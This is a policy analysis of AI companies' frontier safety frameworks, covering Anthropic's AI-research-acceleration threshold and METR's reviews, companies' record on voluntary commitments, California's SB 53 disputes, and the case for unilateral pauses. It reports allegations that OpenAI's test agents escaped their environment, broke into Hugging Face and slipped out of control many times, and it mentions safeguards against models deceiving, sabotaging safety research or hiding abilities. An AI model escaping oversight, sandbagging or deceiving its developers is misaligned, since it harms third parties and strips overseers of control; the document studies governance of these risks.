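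The SaferAI figures are evidence that immature science does not explain most of the vagueness. A company that adopted the best practices of its peers would score 54%, triple the median, and at least one company had already written something for each of those practices. If immature science were the main cause, the frameworks would all be vague in much the same places, and a company would gain little by borrowing from its peers.

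The median company is also furthest behind best practice in governance, by 55 points, even though governance depends least on the science. A company can appoint a risk officer, involve its internal auditors or state who can veto a release without having a better test for biological risk. In risk analysis, which does depend on the science, the gap is only 22 points, and even the imagined company scores just 39%. Stelling and colleagues suggest a similar explanation: governance can draw on precedents from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed.

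However, the 54% figure is based on written commitments, which a company may later find it can't keep. Anthropic had the best score of the twelve, but soon afterwards rewrote its policy, partly because it doubted that it could meet the highest levels alone. No company has tried to follow all the best practices at once, either. Still, this objection applies much more to costly safeguards than to a clear statement of who decides. Companies can be excused for much of the vagueness in their thresholds because the science is young, but that is little excuse for being vague about who applies them.

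### A threshold with a number in it

Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research is a useful test of whether precision helps, because it contains a number: it is meant to mark the point at which AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic worries that AI systems will do so much of the work of building their successors that people lose track of what is happening.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy described AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". When Anthropic reworded the passage in version 3.1, it acknowledged that this doubling could mean either that models improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive.

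The two readings can give very different results. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic staff said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR estimated that the models themselves were improving about twice as fast as before. Faster work may not speed up progress by the same amount, because researchers still have to wait for training runs, and quick experiments may produce nothing worth keeping. If the polls were even roughly right, Anthropic was far past the threshold on the productivity reading.

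The policy in force since July 2026 uses the other reading. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can reach the threshold in two ways. It can build a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or it can "observe or expect" that its models are improving at twice the normal pace.

The second route requires the pace of progress to be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help. Automated research has to be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the increase, so a doubling that came only from hiring or more computing power would not count. The trend would also have to be likely to bring even faster progress if it continued. Apart from the factor of two, these conditions are matters of judgment.

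### The August report and METR's review of it

Anthropic's Risk Reports are supposed to assess the risks of its models. The first, in February 2026, relied partly on a survey of how staff used the models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

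Anthropic published its second report in August and again rated the risk from automated research as low. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company sounded less sure this time because its best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that the models scored too high for the tests to show further progress. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

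METR could also read the private version, which was less definite. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

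In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that they had not.

So METR and Anthropic largely agreed on the facts. Their dispute was mostly about whether the public wording conveyed how close the call was. That dispute was possible only because the threshold contained a number. If Anthropic had promised to act when AI "substantially" accelerated its research, METR would have had no figure to compare with 1.97.

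### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR published a broader study the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

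Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 that score had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

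Those ranges include values above and below two, so the measurement is too imprecise to show whether Anthropic has met its threshold. The estimate also depends on which models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got a factor of 1.4 when it included models from all developers. One possible reason for the difference is that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, which would make the later improvement look steeper. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

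The estimate also depends on Anthropic's unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7, in a recent Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. Someone who sees only the released models could reasonably conclude that progress had jumped once and then returned to its usual rate. Outsiders would then need Anthropic's own data to tell that the company was near its threshold.

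METR also measured its factor of two against a different baseline from the policy's. It compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, part of which was fairly slow for Anthropic. The policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress the company made without much help from AI. And METR's finding concerns well-specified tasks, whose results a computer or a person can easily grade. It is less clear how much faster models are improving at open-ended work, such as choosing which experiment to run.

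### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

The policy also requires a judgment about what caused the acceleration, which is even harder to establish than its pace. METR thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part when progress sped up in late 2025. It guessed that by October 2026, AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that computing power had not simply grown faster. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much was due to AI, and one researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

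*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, contains a rival explanation, posted after METR's report. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Nobody attributed that speedup to AIs doing research, because AI agents were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed a similar change only in late 2025. The writer suggested that Anthropic might have been getting the same benefit from the same kind of training, about a year later.

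If this is right, Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast without the company reaching its threshold. METR found that the unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a single jump, but that doesn't settle the question, since OpenAI's faster pace in 2024 lasted too. METR had other evidence about the causes, but readers cannot weigh it. METR disclosed that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its responsible scaling officer, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could help other companies go faster.

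Informed people reached different conclusions from the same public material. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the study, did not see the redacted evidence, and was giving a personal view. Two weeks later, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

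### Two answers in two days

Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares to the public, and its filings had to warn investors about risks. Zinner traced how one warning changed. On 26 October, Anthropic wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its development until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

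On 9 November Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model. The company did not think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also did not think the model was close to replacing its research staff. The next day Anthropic filed another amendment with the securities regulator, in which it said that the company had met the threshold. It had based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models.

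Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the system card is about one model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading. The policy's wording, "observe or expect", allows this. The wording has a good reason behind it, since a benchmark shows faster progress only after the research behind it is finished, and a company that waits for proof will act too late. Anthropic had just told investors that it had once failed to notice an acceleration for a while, and this time it declared the threshold met without waiting for proof.

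But only the company can apply a threshold that depends on its own expectations. METR could test Anthropic's claim about July against data, whereas the November decision rests on forecasts. Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR says the redactions prevented it from describing forecasts for future models, among other things. This time Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met early. Under the same wording, a company that wanted to delay the decision could say that it did not expect a doubling yet, and outsiders would have little evidence to contradict it.

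The decision's importance depends on what Anthropic has to do next. Its policy describes keeping records of all critical development work and using AI to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic also plans ambitious security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better internal testing of its safeguards against misuse. None of these measures commits Anthropic to slowing down, since it had withdrawn its pause commitment in February.

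Anthropic said in the filing that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic's policy recommends that the whole industry take more demanding measures in this situation, but the company writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

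## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

A company can fall short of what it seemed to promise by breaking the commitment, keeping it late, keeping it in form only, or rewriting it before having to act on it. When Anthropic declared its research threshold met in November 2026, it could not be accused of breaking its promise to stop, because it had withdrawn that promise nine months earlier. Critics tend to describe all four kinds of shortfall as violations, but they need different remedies. A deadline would prevent a late report, for instance, but not a rewritten rule.

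### The release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google did three of the four with a single model in 2025. The promises it made when it signed the Seoul pledge the year before included assessing a frontier model's risks before deploying it, taking account of outside evaluations "as appropriate". It also promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in that assessment.

According to *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, by the campaign group PauseAI, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March without publishing anything about safety tests. The company was promoting it as its most capable model yet (Fortune, 2025). On 3 April a Google manager said there was no safety report because the release was "experimental". Google published a report on 16 April, when it relabelled essentially the same model a "preview", and a longer one in late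 June.

Google's safety report was about three weeks late by critics' standard. But the promise to assess risks sets no publication deadline, and Google said it had tested the model internally before release. PauseAI accuses Google only of violating the spirit of that promise.

Google did worse on the promise to explain who else was involved. Its first report mentioned no outside testers. On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" but did not name them, which satisfied the promise in form only. When Fortune asked whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model, Google did not answer. PauseAI calls this an explicit violation. Although Google could argue that it was merely late, since this promise has no deadline either, PauseAI seems right about those months, because Google did not explain who was involved even when asked.

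In August a group of British lawmakers sent Google a letter accusing it of a breach of trust and asking it to define deployment clearly and set a timetable for future safety reports. A Google spokesperson told TIME that "we're fulfilling our public commitments" and that the institute was among the model's testers. But by Google's account, the institute received the model only after its release, too late to influence that decision. Google faced no visible consequences beyond the letter and bad press.

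Fortune (2025) described Meta's report on its Llama 4 model as about as thin as Google's first one. OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1, on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models beat it on many benchmarks. That may have been consistent with OpenAI's 2023 promises to the White House, which covered only models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time.

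Anthropic rewrote one of its commitments when it loosened its ASL-3 security standard eight days before putting the standard into effect. It recorded the change publicly, so nobody can accuse it of hiding the revision or of breaching the new text, but outsiders can't tell whether it would have met the original standard.

### Sixteen companies and their promises to the White House

Individual episodes like these attract attention because something went wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often companies keep their commitments. The best systematic evidence concerns an older set of promises, the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

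Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the original text. A company earned a point if its own public documents, as of 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

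The average score was 53%, and no company had a perfect one.

| Joined | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, Amazon 67%, Meta 67%, Inflection 37% | 69% |
| September 2023 | IBM 53%, Nvidia 50%, Salesforce 50%, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43%, Scale AI 40%, Adobe 37%, Stability AI 37% | 45% |
| July 2024 | Apple 13% | 13% |

The first group had two extra months to publish evidence, but both 2023 groups had more than fifteen months. Wang and colleagues therefore suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. The six highest-scoring companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on meeting such commitments. Inflection, which signed in the first group but did not belong to the forum, scored about the same as the lower-scoring companies in the second group.

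Scores varied about as much from one commitment to another.

| What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|
| Mark AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and safety | 64% |
| Research risks to society and protect privacy and children | 55% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
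| Have insiders and outsiders attack models to find dangerous behaviour ("red-teaming") | 35% |
| Help address society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 23% |

The top score is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and received most of their points by default. The other eight averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The bottom score depends on Palantir, which gets full marks for protecting weights in the study's detailed tables. The study's introduction instead lists Palantir among eleven companies with zero and gives an average of 17%. The figures here follow the tables, which match the study's overall averages.

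Companies scored lower on some individual promises than any of these averages. No company showed that it had helped citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. They were also the only companies whose red-teaming covered every risk on the White House's list.

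### Silence and breach

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence that the company kept its commitment. The company may have broken it, or may have kept it without publishing anything. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reasons not to disclose how they guard their model weights, the area where they scored lowest.

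Anthropic received no point for restricting access to its weights to the staff who need it. Less than five months after the study's cut-off date, it published its ASL-3 report, which describes temporary access and approval by a second person. We can't determine from the score whether some of those restrictions already existed or Anthropic introduced all of them after the cut-off date. Some companies on the list also developed few models of their own, so the promise to protect weights hardly applied to them.

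The scores can also be too generous. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even where a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned its point on child protection by partnering with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. The study also doesn't show that the commitments caused any of the conduct it credits, since a company with a point for red-teaming might have done the same testing without promising to.

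Still, Wang and colleagues rejected some claims of compliance. Meta said it had fulfilled the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers had already counted that material as public reporting and were looking for information beyond it. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for people who report security flaws, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

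### Disputes since California's law took effect

Until January 2026, a company that ignored its own framework mainly risked criticism. Under California's SB 53, a large developer now also risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation, so a dispute about the framework's wording can become a legal dispute.

The first such dispute came within weeks. In February OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and rated it High in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes the rating as a precaution, because the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold. The Preparedness Framework also calls for safeguards against a model with that rating deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

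*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the extra safeguards were necessary only when a High rating came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said this model lacked that ability. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the model's safety report. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me".

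OpenAI published the narrower reading together with the model that benefited from it, so the effect was close to rewriting the rule at the moment it applied, even if OpenAI is right about what it originally meant. OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties differently. It could not establish that the model was dangerous in cybersecurity, so it assumed that it was. It had no definitive way to measure autonomy either, but it relied on substitute tests and its staff's judgment to conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary. The Midas Project pointed out that the model's less advanced predecessor had already led public benchmarks for autonomous work.

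The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. By September the Midas Project was alleging that OpenAI had also broken its Frontier Governance Framework, which it had written separately to satisfy the law. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the new framework sorts risks into numbered tiers, but that OpenAI had published no tiers for its two GPT-5.6 releases or for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance and referred to the older Preparedness Framework, under which it had published ratings for these models.

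OpenAI promised less than the accusation suggests. It wrote that it estimates these risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". For biological and cyber risks, the ratings it did publish give much the same information. It has not defined tiers for harmful manipulation, so it had none to assign.

The Midas Project's complaint is strongest on loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down a model, because the Preparedness Framework has no category for it. OpenAI did define three tiers for loss of control, though it called them mostly "exploratory". In the document that defines them, OpenAI also stated without qualification that it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it made such an estimate for Astra, a model it released weeks after other OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face, it has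 not made the estimate public. OpenAI might still have done what it said if it made an estimate and kept it private, but not if it never made one.

The break-in led California to sue OpenAI in November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company "failed to comply with its own internal policies". According to the complaint, OpenAI had assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. The state alleges that for weeks the company missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped from their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI has admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state still has to prove these allegations.

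The state based the case on its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. Mission Local reported that, according to the governor's officials, the attack did not trigger SB 53. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). In November, Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups also turned to unfair-competition law, requesting court orders against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX (*Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

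### Costly promises that companies kept

Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 is the clearest case of a company keeping a voluntary commitment. Anthropic could not show that Claude Opus 4 was well short of its threshold for weapons, so it applied the stronger protections it had promised, although it could have avoided them by reading ambiguous test results more generously. The late change to the security standard weakens the example, but Anthropic still did most of what it had said it would do.

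OpenAI's slowdown of GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 is a second, less clear case. OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards, but OpenAI slowed development and paused only some of the work. Whether this met the requirement depends on when the model counted as Critical. In August OpenAI said only that it could not rule out a Critical rating, and by the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had also judged the safeguards sufficient. OpenAI acted on its commitment even though this slowed development, but it also chose the date on which the commitment fully applied.

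### Which promises companies keep

The White House study partly supports the expectation that companies keep easy promises and drop demanding ones. All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which also helps them market those models. All sixteen belonged to a forum for sharing information, but fewer than half could show that a forum they belonged to shared information about risks.

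But companies do not always keep promises that are easy to keep. Half of them showed no evidence of keeping the promise to reward outsiders who find flaws, even though such rewards are specific and work best when a company advertises them. Google could have kept its promise about outside testers with one sentence. In both cases, a company lost little by doing nothing, at least until somebody complained.

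The two costly promises that companies kept also tied a named level of danger to a particular response, and each company had to decide whether a new model had reached that level while preparing it. The safeguards served the companies' own interests too, since developers don't want thieves to copy their best models or their agents to attack other firms. Two cases from two companies are enough to show that a company can keep a costly promise, but not which of these features mattered most.

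Vague promises are harder to assess because almost any conduct can satisfy them. The companies promised the White House, in a single sentence, to empower their trust and safety teams and to advance safety research. Twelve of the sixteen got credit for the research and only two for the teams. The gap may reflect the researchers' criteria more than the companies' conduct, because credit for the teams required evidence of adequate resources or real authority. Wang and colleagues initially disagreed about a quarter of the verdicts, and they name ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreement. If careful readers of the same documents disagree that often, a company can usually defend its conduct.

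Specific wording makes a breach easier to prove, which gives a company reason to keep its commitment or to amend it before breaking it. Anthropic both kept and amended commitments under ASL-3 within about a week.

Most of the disputed cases concern missing or late documents, probably because outsiders can easily see when a report has not appeared. They can't see whether a company monitors its experiments as promised, so the public record probably understates how often companies break promises about their internal conduct. According to the state's complaint, OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told it.

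## Competition between developers and the promise to pause

Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026 mainly on the grounds that a company that pauses alone can make the world less safe. If that is right, better wording and stricter checks won't make voluntary promises to pause reliable, because even a company that sincerely wants to keep one would have a good reason to break it.

### The case against stopping alone

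Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains the argument in compressed form. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. At some level of capability, adequate safeguards will take so long or cost so much that a company that waits for them falls behind.
2. Its competitors will not wait.
3. A company that falls behind loses its ability to do safety research on the most capable models, along with much of its influence.
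4. The companies that take the lead will have weaker protections, so the total risk will be higher than if the careful company had kept going.

The first two premises explain why a company might not want to pause. All four together are supposed to show that it shouldn't pause, even if it cares only about safety.

Anthropic's experience so far doesn't support the first premise, since the company called the cost of its ASL-3 safeguards reasonable. But that premise concerns safeguards at later levels, such as protecting model weights against the best state hackers. The second premise was a forecast, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

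Amodei has since weakened the third premise. In a footnote to the November 2026 essay, he wrote that a responsible company can raise its rivals' standards even when it isn't the leader, though less strongly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, uses this concession to argue that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race by racing for first place, and that it could exert some of the same good influence from second.

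The fourth premise depends on how a company rates itself against its rivals. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gave illustrative numbers. Suppose Anthropic thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly, and a 60% chance if someone else does. Stopping alone then appears to make a good outcome less likely, although the 20% risk that remains if Anthropic continues is still frightening.

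The arithmetic is fine, but every developer can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all act on that belief, none of them pauses. The 60% figure may also depend on what Anthropic does. If rivals hurry partly because Anthropic is ahead, they might slow down when Anthropic does.

### A two-company example

Suppose companies A and B must each choose whether to hold back a model until its safeguards are ready or proceed without them. The numbers show how good each company considers each outcome to be for itself.

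| | B holds back | B proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A proceeds** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by proceeding and only 3 by holding back. If B proceeds, A gets 2 by proceeding and only 1 by holding back. A therefore does better by proceeding whatever B does, and the same is true of B. Both proceed and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest form of a collective action problem.

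A simple promise doesn't help. If A promises to hold back no matter what, B still gets 4 by proceeding and only 3 by holding back, so B proceeds and A gets 1.

Now suppose A promises to hold back if B does, and to proceed if B proceeds. B can no longer get 4. It gets 3 by holding back and 2 by proceeding, so it holds back. But A could then get 4 by secretly breaking its word, so each needs to be able to check what the other is doing.

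Imperfect checks can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a company that secretly proceeds gets 4 if nobody notices, and 2 if the other company notices and proceeds as well. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p* = 4 − 2*p* on average. This is less than the 3 that each company gets if both pause when *p* is greater than one half. With these numbers, inspectors who catch more than half of all cheating would be enough, provided that they catch it before the cheater gains a lasting lead.

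The result also depends on the payoff to a company that holds back alone, which was assumed to be 1. Suppose it is actually 2.5. If B proceeds, A now does better by holding back (2.5) than by proceeding (2), so A has reason to keep a promise to pause even when B makes none. But B still has no reason to pause, because it gets 4 by proceeding while A holds back. Each company would like the other to hold back, and if both proceed in the hope that the other will, they get 2 each again.

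Holding back alone might be worth more than 2 for several reasons. Customers, recruits and investors may reward a company for being careful. One company racing may also be less dangerous than two, and the companies' own staff are exposed to that danger. A short delay also sets a company back less than a long one. Much of the disagreement between Anthropic and its critics is about whether the value of holding back alone is closer to 1 or to 2.5.

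Real competition involves more than two companies, so a promise to hold back if everyone else does can fail if a single company refuses. The numbers in the example also reflect only the companies' interests. People outside the companies bear much of the risk and might rank the four outcomes differently.

### Anthropic's promise and its footnote

Anthropic described its original policy as "a public commitment" not to train or release potentially catastrophic models without adequate protections. Williams and Freund quote this description in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, and trace an exception to the commitment that most readers seem to have missed.

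Under the 2023 version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, extended the exception to ordinary competitors. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. It would then also put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

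From then on, Anthropic's promise was in principle conditional on what its rivals did, though the condition was in a footnote. Anthropic's changelog describes the October 2024 version as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards, and its long list of notable changes doesn't include the broader exception.

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic gave the impression that the promise was binding and failed to correct that impression. Some people have therefore lost trust in the company's other commitments. Other critics object that the promise was stronger than Anthropic now suggests. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has called it an "implied" unilateral commitment, although the sentence that made the promise contains the words "public commitment".

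These complaints are compatible because the main text was firm but the footnote was not. The charge that Anthropic misled its readers seems fair, at least for the period after October 2024. A company that knows it may have to follow its rivals can say so in the same sentence as the promise.

### What version 3.0 changed

In version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It dropped the commitment to pause and the plan to define a series of increasingly strict safety levels in advance. It also made security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves a recommendation to the industry.

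Anthropic also removed an earlier warning point for automated research, which a model would have reached once it could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic had promised to make an affirmative case at that point that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its list of risks as well, and Williams and Freund found no explanation for this in the policy.

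Anthropic kept its existing protections, promising to maintain or improve its ASL-3 safeguards, keep an executive responsible for the policy, and let staff report violations anonymously. About once a year, an outside party would check whether the company had followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

The main additions were the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is for Anthropic's own testers to get better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will "strive to avoid" making them easier simply because it can't reach them.

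The Risk Reports also cover some models that the public never sees, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company must acknowledge in these reports when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that a model adds little risk, the report needs approval from the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

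A smaller promise to pause remains in an appendix. It applies to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined by the research threshold that it later said had been met. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It may end this delay once it no longer has a significant lead. If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will delay until it at least matches them.

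The second of these promises closely resembles the conditional promise in the two-company example. Its weakness is that Anthropic itself decides whether the evidence is strong enough, and it concedes that in many cases it will lack the information to tell. A single careless rival also releases Anthropic from the promise. Neither promise requires any delay in a close race against companies whose safeguards are hard to judge, which has been the usual situation. Later versions of the policy, including the one in force since July 2026, revised the research threshold.

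### Whether the change was justified

Anthropic gave another reason for the change besides competition. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced the company to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, so it had an incentive not to make that declaration. Without that incentive, Anthropic could be more candid about risk.

The later record only partly supports this. In November 2026, Anthropic quickly declared its research threshold met, when doing so no longer obliged it to stop. But in August, also under the new policy, its public report had made the threshold sound further away than Anthropic privately estimated. If Anthropic was reluctant to admit it was close to the threshold, fear of a forced pause can't have been the only cause.

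Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, had mixed views on the change. At first they disliked it, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A company that broke a commitment to pause by releasing a model would face public anger and perhaps regulation, but one that admits in a report that the risk is too high and then releases the model anyway probably won't. An actual pause would also have signalled to the world that the danger was serious.

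They became more positive as they studied the details. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they considered it better for the company to admit this than to retain a promise it would not keep. They also valued the new reports, although Anthropic still sets its own goals and largely grades itself.

Even so, they thought Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for its rivals. For example, it could have promised a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it released models above a certain capability. They also said that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic ought to push harder for regulation. And they worried that other companies would use its example as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

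Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was harsher, objecting that the new policy has no gate before release: "You can just release things." This slightly overstates the case, because the responsible executive must still approve relevant releases. But the policy no longer sets a level of safety that a model must reach before approval. Mowshowitz also worried that a company with no commitment to pause would stop maintaining the practical ability to pause.

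### How companies adjust to their rivals

Anthropic isn't the only company to have made its safeguards depend on its competitors.

| Framework | When rivals' conduct matters | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A bad actor is about to cause a global catastrophe | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards, and presses the US government to act |
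| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its requirements if it says so publicly, overall risk does not meaningfully rise, and it stays more protective than the rival |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic has a clear lead, or all relevant rivals can show that they are safe | Anthropic must delay until its own safeguards are good enough |

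In the first three rows, the company starts with strict safeguards and may relax them in response to a rival's behaviour. In the last row, Anthropic starts with weaker obligations, which become stricter only if its rivals behave well or it has a clear lead. The difference matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing. OpenAI must then keep its safeguards in place, because its clause requires it to confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system before relaxing them. Anthropic's 2026 policy allows it to proceed in the same situation.

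Google DeepMind moved in the same direction a year before Anthropic. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

OpenAI's clause is the most careful of these, but it doesn't prevent a gradual decline in safeguards. If every company had such a clause, the others could still lower their safeguards toward the level of the least careful developer.

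### The pauses of November 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way to slow AI development together. Its co-founder Jack Clark told CNN that the industry was driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake. According to Quartz (2026), the company did not call for an immediate unilateral pause. On 30 November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was now holding back in several ways without waiting for an agreement.

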